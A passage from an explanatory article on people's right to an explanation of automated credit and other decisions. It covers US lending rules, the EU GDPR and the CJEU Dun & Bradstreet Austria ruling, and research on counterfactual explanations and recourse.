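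Attribution can still be useful. Shapley values add up exactly to the gap they explain, and a lender that fixes its baseline and its groups in advance can treat every applicant alike. But "the principal reasons" then depend partly on conventions the lender chose, and a notice that lists two or three factors doesn't disclose them. The CFPB warned in a note to its 2022 circular that post hoc methods only approximate a model. It added that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with some models.

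### The two circulars

In 2022, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complicated for them to identify those reasons accurately. The duty is the same whatever the technology, and a lender cannot defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model. If a model makes accurate reasons impossible, the lender may not use it for the decision.

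One of Regulation B's sample forms lists 23 common reasons, such as "length of employment", with a box for each and another for "other". Some models use data that nobody had in mind when drafting the list. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick whichever box came closest when the actual reason was not listed.

Its main example was a lender whose model rejects an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be a sufficient reason, even if the lender believed that profession affects future earnings. Another example was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had done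 something similar, reducing customers' credit limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB also reasoned, sensibly, that because lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters, they need to be especially precise about what the factor was. An applicant who is told the reason was "income" when it was really their profession will look for the problem in the wrong place.

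The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, published on 12 May 2025, withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The agency said that it now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised to keep reviewing the documents, but said that in the meantime it would not prioritize action against companies that departed from them.

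The agency did not argue that the circulars had misread the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* counts 67 withdrawn documents and finds no challenge to the analysis or conclusions of any of them. The circulars were never binding, and their withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which are. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires that reasons accurately describe the factors a lender used, and the appendix with the sample forms still warns against simply ticking the closest listed reason.

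A lender that gives a false reason because it doesn't understand its model is therefore breaking the same rule as before. It no longer has an explicit warning, and it may fear the CFPB less. Other authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission, the bank regulators and the states, can still act.

### The dispute over bank supervision in 2026

As the CFPB has pulled back, attention has turned to the agencies that supervise banks. In April 2026 two of these agencies, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider them novel and fast-changing.

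On 4 November the OCC followed with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI for credit decisions and many other purposes. The agency uses "super intelligence" for everything usually called artificial intelligence, after a recent executive order. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework creates no enforceable standards and does not change banks' legal duties. The OCC does acknowledge in the framework that the complexity and opacity of these systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

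Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this is far too little. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework doesn't address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to work out what AI means for fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain why a model had refused someone. In a longer report that month, the group called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

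The Act already gives refused applicants a right to reasons, so the call for a guarantee is a little odd. In an August response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026) itself wrote that the Act already requires specific and accurate reasons, and that regulators should enforce it and reject complexity as an excuse. It also wanted the agencies to bring generative AI and AI agents back under their guidance on models. The dispute is therefore mostly about enforcement. A right to accurate reasons does little for applicants if nobody checks the reasons against the model, and applicants can't do that themselves.

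Where the data came from can also affect what a borrower learns. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. It adds that if a lender refuses a borrower because of rental history in a report from a credit bureau or similar company, the lender must identify that company, and she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the history came from some other outside source, she has a right to learn the nature of the information, but only if she asks in writing within 60 days.

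### Beyond credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers, but only when they act on a consumer report. A job applicant whom a program rejects based on a CV and a video interview may have no right to reasons under either federal law.

Some states are starting to fill this gap. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will apply to companies that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, health care and loans. A company must notify people before using the software on them. Afterwards, if someone asks, it must explain the system's logic well enough for them to understand how the system processed their data to produce its output about them. It must also explain how it used that output to reach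 its decision. Companies may withhold trade secrets. Colorado's SB 26-189 also introduces disclosure duties on 1 January 2027.

Consumer advocates complained when California's privacy agency narrowed the rules to software that replaces human judgement. An earlier draft had also covered software that strongly influences it. A company can now avoid the rules by having a person review the software's output, as long as that person has the authority to overrule it. The rules will also leave out many loan applicants, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

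Where the California rules do apply, they require an explanation that lets people understand how a system turned their data into a result, so a company would have to describe at least part of the procedure. Under the federal Regulation B, "debt ratio, missed payments" would be enough if those were the principal reasons, though it would hardly explain how the system reached its result.

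## Third view: people are owed an understandable account of the procedure

On this view, the lender should explain how it turns an applicant's data into a decision, in words she can follow. "Debt ratio, missed payments" names two factors and stops there. A fair letter would go further:

"We lend to applicants who score at least 480. Everyone starts with 500 points. We add 2 points for each thousand of income and 5 for each year of credit history. We subtract 3 points for each percent of income that goes to repaying debts, and 40 for each missed payment. With an income of 30 thousand, debt repayments that take 40% of it, four years of credit history and one missed payment, you scored 420."

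With this letter, the applicant can object to the lender's rule as well as its data. The formula ignores the age and size of a missed payment, so a small bill she forgot six years ago counts against her as much as a loan instalment she skipped last month. She would not have learned this from the list of reasons, and she or a consumer group might think it unreasonable.

The procedure in the letter also stays the same whichever group the lender compares her with, unlike principal reasons. And because the lender uses the same calculation for every applicant, a friend who also applied could put in their own figures and check whether the result matches the lender's.

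Explaining the procedure requires a longer letter and some arithmetic. This is harder for a lender with a complicated model, which can't describe the whole procedure in a paragraph and has to simplify it, perhaps wrongly. European law comes closest to this view, and much of the argument there is about what such an account must contain.

### What the GDPR says

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its rules on automated decisions are spread over several articles.

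Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

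Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people about automated decisions without waiting for them to ask. Article 13 covers data that the organisation collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data that it gets elsewhere, for instance from a credit bureau. Article 15 lets people request the same information, along with a copy of their data. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as what the processing means for the person and its expected consequences. Under Article 12, the organisation must provide all this concisely and intelligibly, in plain language.

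Recital 71 states that people should be able to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but Article 22's list of safeguards doesn't include an explanation. Recitals are the introductory statements of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the regulation doesn't entitle people to an explanation of individual decisions. Lawmakers had considered putting an explanation among the binding safeguards but left it in the recital, which suggested that they didn't want to make it a duty. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain, so "the logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses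 the same words, so it should mean the same thing. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the lender scores people on four factors, but she would have no right to know how it decided to refuse her.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system so neatly from the individual result. The scorecard supports their doubt, since anyone with the formula and the applicant's data can work out her score.

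In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) raised a more practical doubt. They thought that even if the right existed, it would leave individuals to police complicated systems, which few people have the time or expertise to do.

Loredan (2026) notes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the right remains controversial among scholars. But the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has answered the main question in a case about a phone contract.

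### CK and the ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, case C-203/22, judgment of 27 February 2025), a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had judged her finances too weak.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. It had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019, finding that CK couldn't understand from that information how the company had predicted her behaviour.

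That ruling became final, but CK still had to get somebody to enforce it. The City of Vienna, whose job this was, refused. It thought D&B had done enough, although D&B had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, this time in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data about CK that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
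- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received on each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, D&B should also hand over a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court had good reason to care whether people can check the information they are given. According to the information D&B had given CK, her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford even €10 a month. The court reasoned that if people can't verify what a company tells them, any company could give them incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

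In February 2022 it therefore put a long list of questions to the CJEU. It asked what makes information "meaningful", whether the information must be enough for the person to contest the decision "in a real, profound and promising way", and whether she must be able to check that the information is accurate. It also asked what should happen when an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

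### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU started with the wording, which differs between the EU's languages. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Spanish to "significant". The judges treated these meanings as complementary because all versions of an EU law are equally valid. For "logic", they noted that the Czech text has a word for "procedure" and the Polish text a word for "principles". They combined the two and concluded that people can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

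The judges gave at least as much weight to the purpose of the law. Article 22 lets people give their point of view and contest a decision, and they can't do either properly if they don't understand the reasons for it. The judges concluded from this and Recital 71 that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This conclusion contradicts Wachter and colleagues' reading on the central point.

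The judges then ruled that a company can't comply by just sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the computation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. For example, a machine-learning model may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. An applicant who received a printout of them all would have the complete procedure but wouldn't understand it. The scorecard's formula is short, so the lender could probably send it if it also explained the terms. Sending only "S = 500 + 2a − 3b + 5c − 40d" would not be enough, even though every number in it is correct.

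The judges also said that a company must explain its system however complicated it is. The company must describe the procedure so that people can understand which of their data it used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds that people must also understand how the company used their data, which is hard to separate from the procedure anyway.

The word "actually" matters because D&B had given CK contradictory information. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score D&B had sent her, D&B must explain how it arrived at the profile it used. Fidelity is therefore part of the legal standard. But the judges didn't say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, and they didn't adopt the expert's list. She can check her own data by asking for a copy, but she may need a regulator or a court to check the rest.

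### Whether a counterfactual is enough

For profiling like D&B's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the loan applicant's might read, "With a debt ratio of 20%, you would have got the loan."

That sentence fits badly with the rest of the judgment. A second lender might refuse everyone whose debt ratio is above 20% and look at nothing else. It could truthfully send her the same sentence. The two lenders follow quite different procedures, since the second ignores her income and her missed payment, but she couldn't tell from the letter which lender she was dealing with.

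A fuller set of counterfactuals would explain much more. The first lender could tell her that any one of these would have got her the loan: an income of 60 thousand, a debt ratio of 20%, or 16 years of credit history. It could add that removing the missed payment alone would not. She would then know all four factors. She could also work out that the lender treats 20 percentage points of debt ratio, 30 thousand of income and 12 years of history as equivalent, because each is worth 60 points. The judges wrote of variation in "the personal data taken into account", which leaves room for this kind of explanation. A lender that sends a single counterfactual takes a risk, because the applicant still may not know which data it used.

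### Who weighs trade secrets

A rival could learn from such a letter too, and D&B had relied on trade secrecy from the beginning. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's privacy can limit what a person receives, but it ruled that a company that thinks the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, but it can't withhold everything.

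Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that this conflicts with the GDPR, because access and trade secrecy must be weighed against each other case by case, and a country can't fix the result in advance. California's new regulations, by contrast, allow companies to withhold trade secrets.

This arrangement protects people only if someone takes the company to an authority or a court, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. She had won a final ruling in 2019, and the CJEU's answer in 2025 sent her case back to the local court in Vienna for a decision.

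### Scores that one company makes and another uses

CK's case also depended on an earlier one. The phone operator had refused her, but D&B had calculated her score. D&B might have said that it had not made the decision, and the operator might have said that it did not know how the score worked. CK would then have received no explanation from either company.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about Germany's best-known credit agency, SCHUFA (C-634/21). According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, producing and passing on a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score determines whether the person gets the contract. The agency that calculates the score then owes the explanation. The Vienna case had been on hold while the court decided the SCHUFA case.

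Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it, because the score then no longer determines the outcome. California left the same gap when it narrowed its rules to software that replaces human judgement.

### Newer European rights

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act are newer laws that add duties to explain, and all three also cover decisions in which a person takes part. The directive governs most consumer loans other than mortgages. The Digital Services Act concerns online platforms, and would protect the applicant if, say, a marketplace suspended the account she uses to sell clothes.

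| Right | What triggers it | What the explanation must contain | How clear it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A request about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, what the processing means for the person and its expected consequences | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, in plain language |
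| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A request, where the lender's credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data | How the lender assessed the person, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | Clear and comprehensible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The part the AI system played in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |
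| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts someone's content or account | The restriction, its duration and scope; the facts; any use of automation; the legal or contractual ground and why it applies; ways to seek redress | Clear and specific |

For a refused borrower, the credit directive matters most. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. The right applies even if a person signs off on the decision, because it is enough that the assessment "involves" automated processing. The borrower can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review its decision. When the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment, so she doesn't need to know the law beforehand.

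The AI Act counts credit scoring as high-risk, so Article 86 covers it too. But the right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so after the credit directive it may add little for an ordinary loan. It should matter more for jobs and education, which have no comparable directive.

The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a week before then, an amendment came into force that postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a job applicant could argue that the right began in August as planned. The employer could reply that a system can't count as high-risk until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Neither answer is safe to rely on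 until a court or the Commission settles the question.

The Digital Services Act gives the most detailed requirements for the content of an explanation, and platforms also send their statements to a public database, where outsiders can check them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample is tiny, a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, and a platform may tell the user more than it files in the database. Still, Article 17 requires this explanation, and providing a field for it evidently doesn't guarantee that platforms supply it.

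### Enforcement

Regulators began applying the SCHUFA ruling to lenders and credit agencies in 2025. In September the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without their consent, datenschutz notizen reports. In November a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

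The largest penalty so far came outside credit, in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers. The French authority, the CNIL, received the original complaint from a human rights group acting for more than 170 drivers, and describes the case in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and drivers who lost their accounts lost their income from the platform.

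The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions Uber made between 2018 and 2022. But the authority's published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches, as PPC Land points out, so the penalty for the missing information is unclear. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews, and planned to appeal.

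A smaller Italian case looks at first like the invented applicant's. On 7 October 2026 Italy's authority, the Garante, issued two decisions about a woman who had applied for a personal loan from Deutsche Bank through the post office, Poste Italiane, where she also worked. According to the bank, applicants hear only the final outcome, from Poste, and see nothing of their credit analysis. The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000.

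Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, explains that the Garante fined the companies over their privacy notices, which should have told the applicant that each company would receive her data. It did not fine them for failing to explain the refusal. The Garante made no finding that the decision was automated and didn't assess the reasons she got. Thornhill concludes from the case that a refused applicant has to know which company made the decision before she can ask for an explanation.

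The 2026 cases show that regulators are willing to punish fully automated decisions and poor notices, but give little guidance on what a good explanation contains. The Dutch authority has started to provide that guidance in a 31-page draft, published for consultation in April, which covers how specific an explanation must be and how far trade secrets can limit it. Days earlier, it had released a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, so a right that people must invoke will not help many of them.

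The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The CJEU derived the right to an explanation partly from the right to contest a decision in Article 22, so it could need to reconsider its reasoning if lawmakers weaken that article.

### Whether explanation software meets the standard

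A lender that uses a scorecard can comply by describing its formula in words, but one that uses a machine-learning model will probably need a post hoc explanation method, whose explanations may differ from what the model "actually applied".

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten common methods from 1 to 5 on qualities relevant to the AI Act's duties. The table gives the ratings for four of them.

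| Method | What it produces | Names only factors that counted | Misses no factor that counted | Covers the model's full reasoning | Gives similar explanations in similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shapley values | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| LIME | A simple model that imitates the real one for people with similar data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Partial dependence plots | Curves of how the average result changes with each factor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

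None of the ten methods got full marks for covering the model's reasoning or for stability, and five got the lowest mark for stability. One of those five was DiCE, which poses a problem for the CJEU's suggestion of a counterfactual. DiCE starts its search at a random point, so an applicant who asked twice might get two different answers. SHAP did best on accuracy, but it breaks down a single result, which a person can read without learning the rule behind it.

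These ratings are informed judgements. The researchers had ChatGPT propose scores, then revised each one after reading the literature on each method. They warn that the scores only rank the methods against each other and do not show whether a method complies with the law. They also did not assess how a company would word an explanation to its recipient, though a company can breach Article 12 of the GDPR through wording alone.

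In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of a credit decision to legal experts. The experts gave mixed verdicts, but found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. If legal experts struggle with such explanations, refused borrowers are unlikely to do better. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including privacy and product liability. They concluded that each area requires different qualities and that current methods fall short, especially on fidelity.

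Some critics think better software won't solve the problem. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights like Article 86 are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. A lawyer expects a cause or a defensible rule, but a model may have only a large number of statistical patterns, and a tidy account of its "principles" could describe rules the model never used. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* also questions whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs suit these legal purposes.

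The criticism is strong against lenders that add an explanation to a model nobody understands, but weaker against the right itself, because the law doesn't oblige anyone to use such a model. A lender could switch to a scorecard and send the applicant the letter above. As under the second view, though, it might then refuse some people who would have repaid.

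## Fourth view: people are owed information they can use to change or challenge the result

Supporters of the fourth view judge an explanation by what the refused applicant can do with it, since she could understand the lender's whole procedure and still be without a loan. Some want her to have recourse, the ability to get a better result by changing something within her power. Others give priority to contestability, the ability to challenge the decision as mistaken or unjustified and have the lender reconsider it.

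In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability to stand up for their own interests when dealing with an institution. This requires information before a decision, so that they can plan for it, and afterwards, so that they can hold the institution to account.

Recourse and contestability require different information. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what would work next time, while someone who contests the refusal thinks the lender made a mistake.

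### Finding the nearest change that works

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, whether the decisions are good or bad for them. Two of the three had argued that year that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, so they recommended this as good practice beyond what the law required. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future, and they thought none of this required understanding the inside of a model. Even the small neural network in one of their examples had 941 weights. The CJEU later suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough in CK's case.

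Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit past data. To find a counterfactual, the software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data instead. It searches for an imaginary person, x′, who makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the imaginary person's score, and y′ is the target score, 480. The first part of the sum grows as the imaginary person's score gets further from the target, and the second part, d, measures how different the imaginary person is from the applicant. The number λ controls how much the target matters. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to 480. Because a search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, the software starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The others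 can serve as extra counterfactuals.

The answer depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Years can't simply be added to percentages, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the amount that the factor typically varies, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all factors, of (size of the change ÷ MAD)

Half of all applicants are within one median absolute deviation (MAD) of the median. Changing a factor that varies a lot therefore adds little to the total.

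Suppose the MAD among the lender's applicants is 15 thousand for income, 15 percentage points for the debt ratio, 10 years for credit history and 1 for missed payments. Each of the following changes would bring the applicant's score to exactly 480.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| 16 years of credit history instead of 4 | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 |
| A debt ratio of 20% instead of 40% | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 |
| No missed payment, and 8 years of credit history | (1 ÷ 1) + (4 ÷ 10) = 1.4 |
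| An income of 60 thousand instead of 30 thousand | 30 ÷ 15 = 2 |

The software lengthens the credit history and changes nothing else, because this adds the most points per unit of distance. One unit is ten years of credit history, which is worth 50 points. A unit is worth 45 points on the debt ratio, 40 on missed payments and 30 on income. Getting some of the points from another factor would increase the total distance.

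This is why the researchers chose the measure. If the software squared the changes before adding them up, halving a change would cut its contribution to a quarter, so it would get a smaller total by changing everything a little. The applicant would learn that she would have passed with an income of about 34 thousand, a debt ratio of 34%, eight years of credit history and two-thirds of a missed payment.

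Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but at first the software proposed fractions and negative numbers. They solved this by trying each permitted value separately. With their preferred distance measure, the software then changed only the entrance exam score and, for Black students, race. For one Black student, the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it covers only some of the factors a result depends on.

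### Changes a person can make

The nearest change that would have got the applicant the loan is a credit history of 16 years, which is no use to her because she can only wait for it. Wachter and colleagues recognised that a counterfactual may rest on facts nobody can change, and recommended giving people several counterfactuals.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the restriction into the search itself. Their software looks for the set of changes, a, with the lowest cost, subject to two conditions:

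- the model approves someone with the data x + a
- a is feasible for this person.

Developers specify which changes are feasible. For example, people can't become younger, lose a doctorate or hold half a credit card. The software then either finds the smallest feasible change or proves that there isn't one. The proof matters because the earlier method could miss a feasible change that existed. If the lender rules out changes to credit history and past payments, the applicant's smallest change under the distances above is to a debt ratio of 20%.

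Ustun and colleagues also used their software to check whole models. They measured difficulty in percentiles, so moving from the middle of the income range to the top tenth counts as a shift of 40. In one test they used records of 30,000 credit card customers and varied a setting that makes a model rely on fewer factors. The setting had little effect on accuracy, but at high values some people had no recourse. For the typical person who had recourse, the minimum shift nearly doubled, from 20 percentiles to 39.

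The cause was a factor recording whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan, and nobody can undo a past default. The researchers suggested asking instead whether the person had defaulted recently. A developer who chose a model for accuracy alone could unknowingly leave some people permanently unable to get a favorable result, even though a nearly as accurate model would make one possible for everyone.

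In another test, they trained a model without any borrowers under 35, who are often missing from credit data. The typical young adult then had to move some factor by at least 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. In a third test, on data about German borrowers, recourse could be harder for one gender than the other at similar levels of risk, even though the model did not use gender.

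These findings also limit what the third view can achieve. A lender could explain clearly that it deducts 200 points from anyone who has ever been bankrupt, but an applicant who had been bankrupt and understood this might still have no realistic way to pass.

But a change that would reverse a decision isn't always good advice. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated, for a 28-year-old, included going from zero to one payment made 60 to 89 days late, which no lender should recommend. The model had evidently learned a pattern that predicted repayment in the data but was no sensible guide to behaviour.

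### Knock-on effects

When people act on advice, they often change more than the factor it mentions. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would give a salary of $100,000 as the target. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a raise of only $10,000 would be enough, because it would also add $3,000 to the bank balance.

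The scorecard contains a similar link. The applicant spends 12 thousand a year on debt repayments, which is 40% of her income. The counterfactual says that she would pass with an income of 60 thousand and everything else the same. But if her debt ratio stayed at 40%, she would have to be repaying 24 thousand a year. If her repayments stay at 12 thousand, her debt ratio falls as her income rises. With an income of 42.5 thousand, it would be about 28.2%, and her score would be:

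500 + 85 − 84.7 + 20 − 40 = 480.3

She therefore needs 12.5 thousand more a year, not 30 thousand. An applicant who thinks she must double her income may reasonably give up, while one who knows the smaller figure might look for a better-paid job.

Advice can also fail because changing one factor changes others. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that their rice would do better at a higher altitude. If they move uphill, the temperature drops, and the yield may not improve. The researchers prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the factors a person changes have no effect on any others.

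They propose searching for actions instead of changes in the data. The software needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the factors affect one another. It first uses the person's data to work out what is particular to them, such as how much they save beyond the usual 30%. It then changes the factor they would act on, recalculates every factor that depends on it, and checks whether the lender's model would approve the application. Among the actions that work, it picks the one that takes the least effort.

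The weakness of this method is that it needs a complete and correct causal model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided needing one because they thought accurate causal models were very hard to build and explain to the public, and often unnecessary. An applicant who only wants to check whether the lender has her income right doesn't need to know how income affects savings. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out her debt ratio, but nobody has reliable equations for how a new job would affect her late payments five years from now.

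### When the advice misleads

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, raise the more basic objection that a change in a feature is not an action. Someone told to increase their income could change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours. If the lender's model also counts length of employment, these actions have very different effects. A new job brings more money but resets the length of employment to zero, so the person may follow the advice and be turned down again. If they stay and wait for a raise, they may need less extra income than the lender said, because their length of employment grows in the meantime.

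A short explanation leaves out most factors, so the applicant may not know that changing one of them could undo the effect of the recommended changes. She would also have to be told what not to change. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their lists, and suggest either naming the factors that must stay the same or recommending slightly larger changes as a safety margin.

Advice can also harm someone in another part of their life. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who is about to take a new job because it has better health insurance. If a lender tells him to spend longer with his current employer, he could get the loan but miss out on the insurance. The loan applicant faces a similar risk, because she could halve her yearly repayments by spreading her debts over many more years, which would satisfy the scorecard but cost her more in interest.

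The lender has its own interests too. It usually sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, so a counterfactual has to describe how to qualify for a particular loan. If that loan is expensive, the applicant may not realise that different changes could get her a cheaper one. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she has made the changes. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, but lenders have little reason to do so voluntarily.

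One reply is to offer people a range of counterfactuals and let them choose, since they know their own lives. A lender could also give them an interactive tool for trying out changes, or ask what they are willing to change. Barocas and colleagues consider these the most promising answers, but the more people can explore a model, the more easily someone can reconstruct it or game it. A lender that instead tried to respect people's autonomy by working out the best advice for each person would have to invade their privacy, because it would need to know about their health, family and plans.

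People do tell lawyers such things, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest, and lenders generally have no such duty to applicants. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest imposing a similar duty on organisations that give these explanations. They would also require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they want research on what people do after receiving one.

Most of these difficulties are easy to solve with a scorecard. The letter proposed under the third view contains the whole formula, so the applicant can test any plan herself, including plans the lender hadn't thought of. Many people won't do the arithmetic, so a lender could reasonably send a few worked suggestions along with the formula. The objections are much stronger against a complicated model, where she can see only the changes the lender chooses to show her.

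Counterfactual explanations also bring this view into conflict with the second. Software that looks for the easiest changes tends to leave out facts that people can't change, even if those facts did the most damage. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual could conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and leave people believing that they controlled the result. Advice on how to qualify is the wrong remedy for someone rejected largely because of race.

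### Grounds for a challenge

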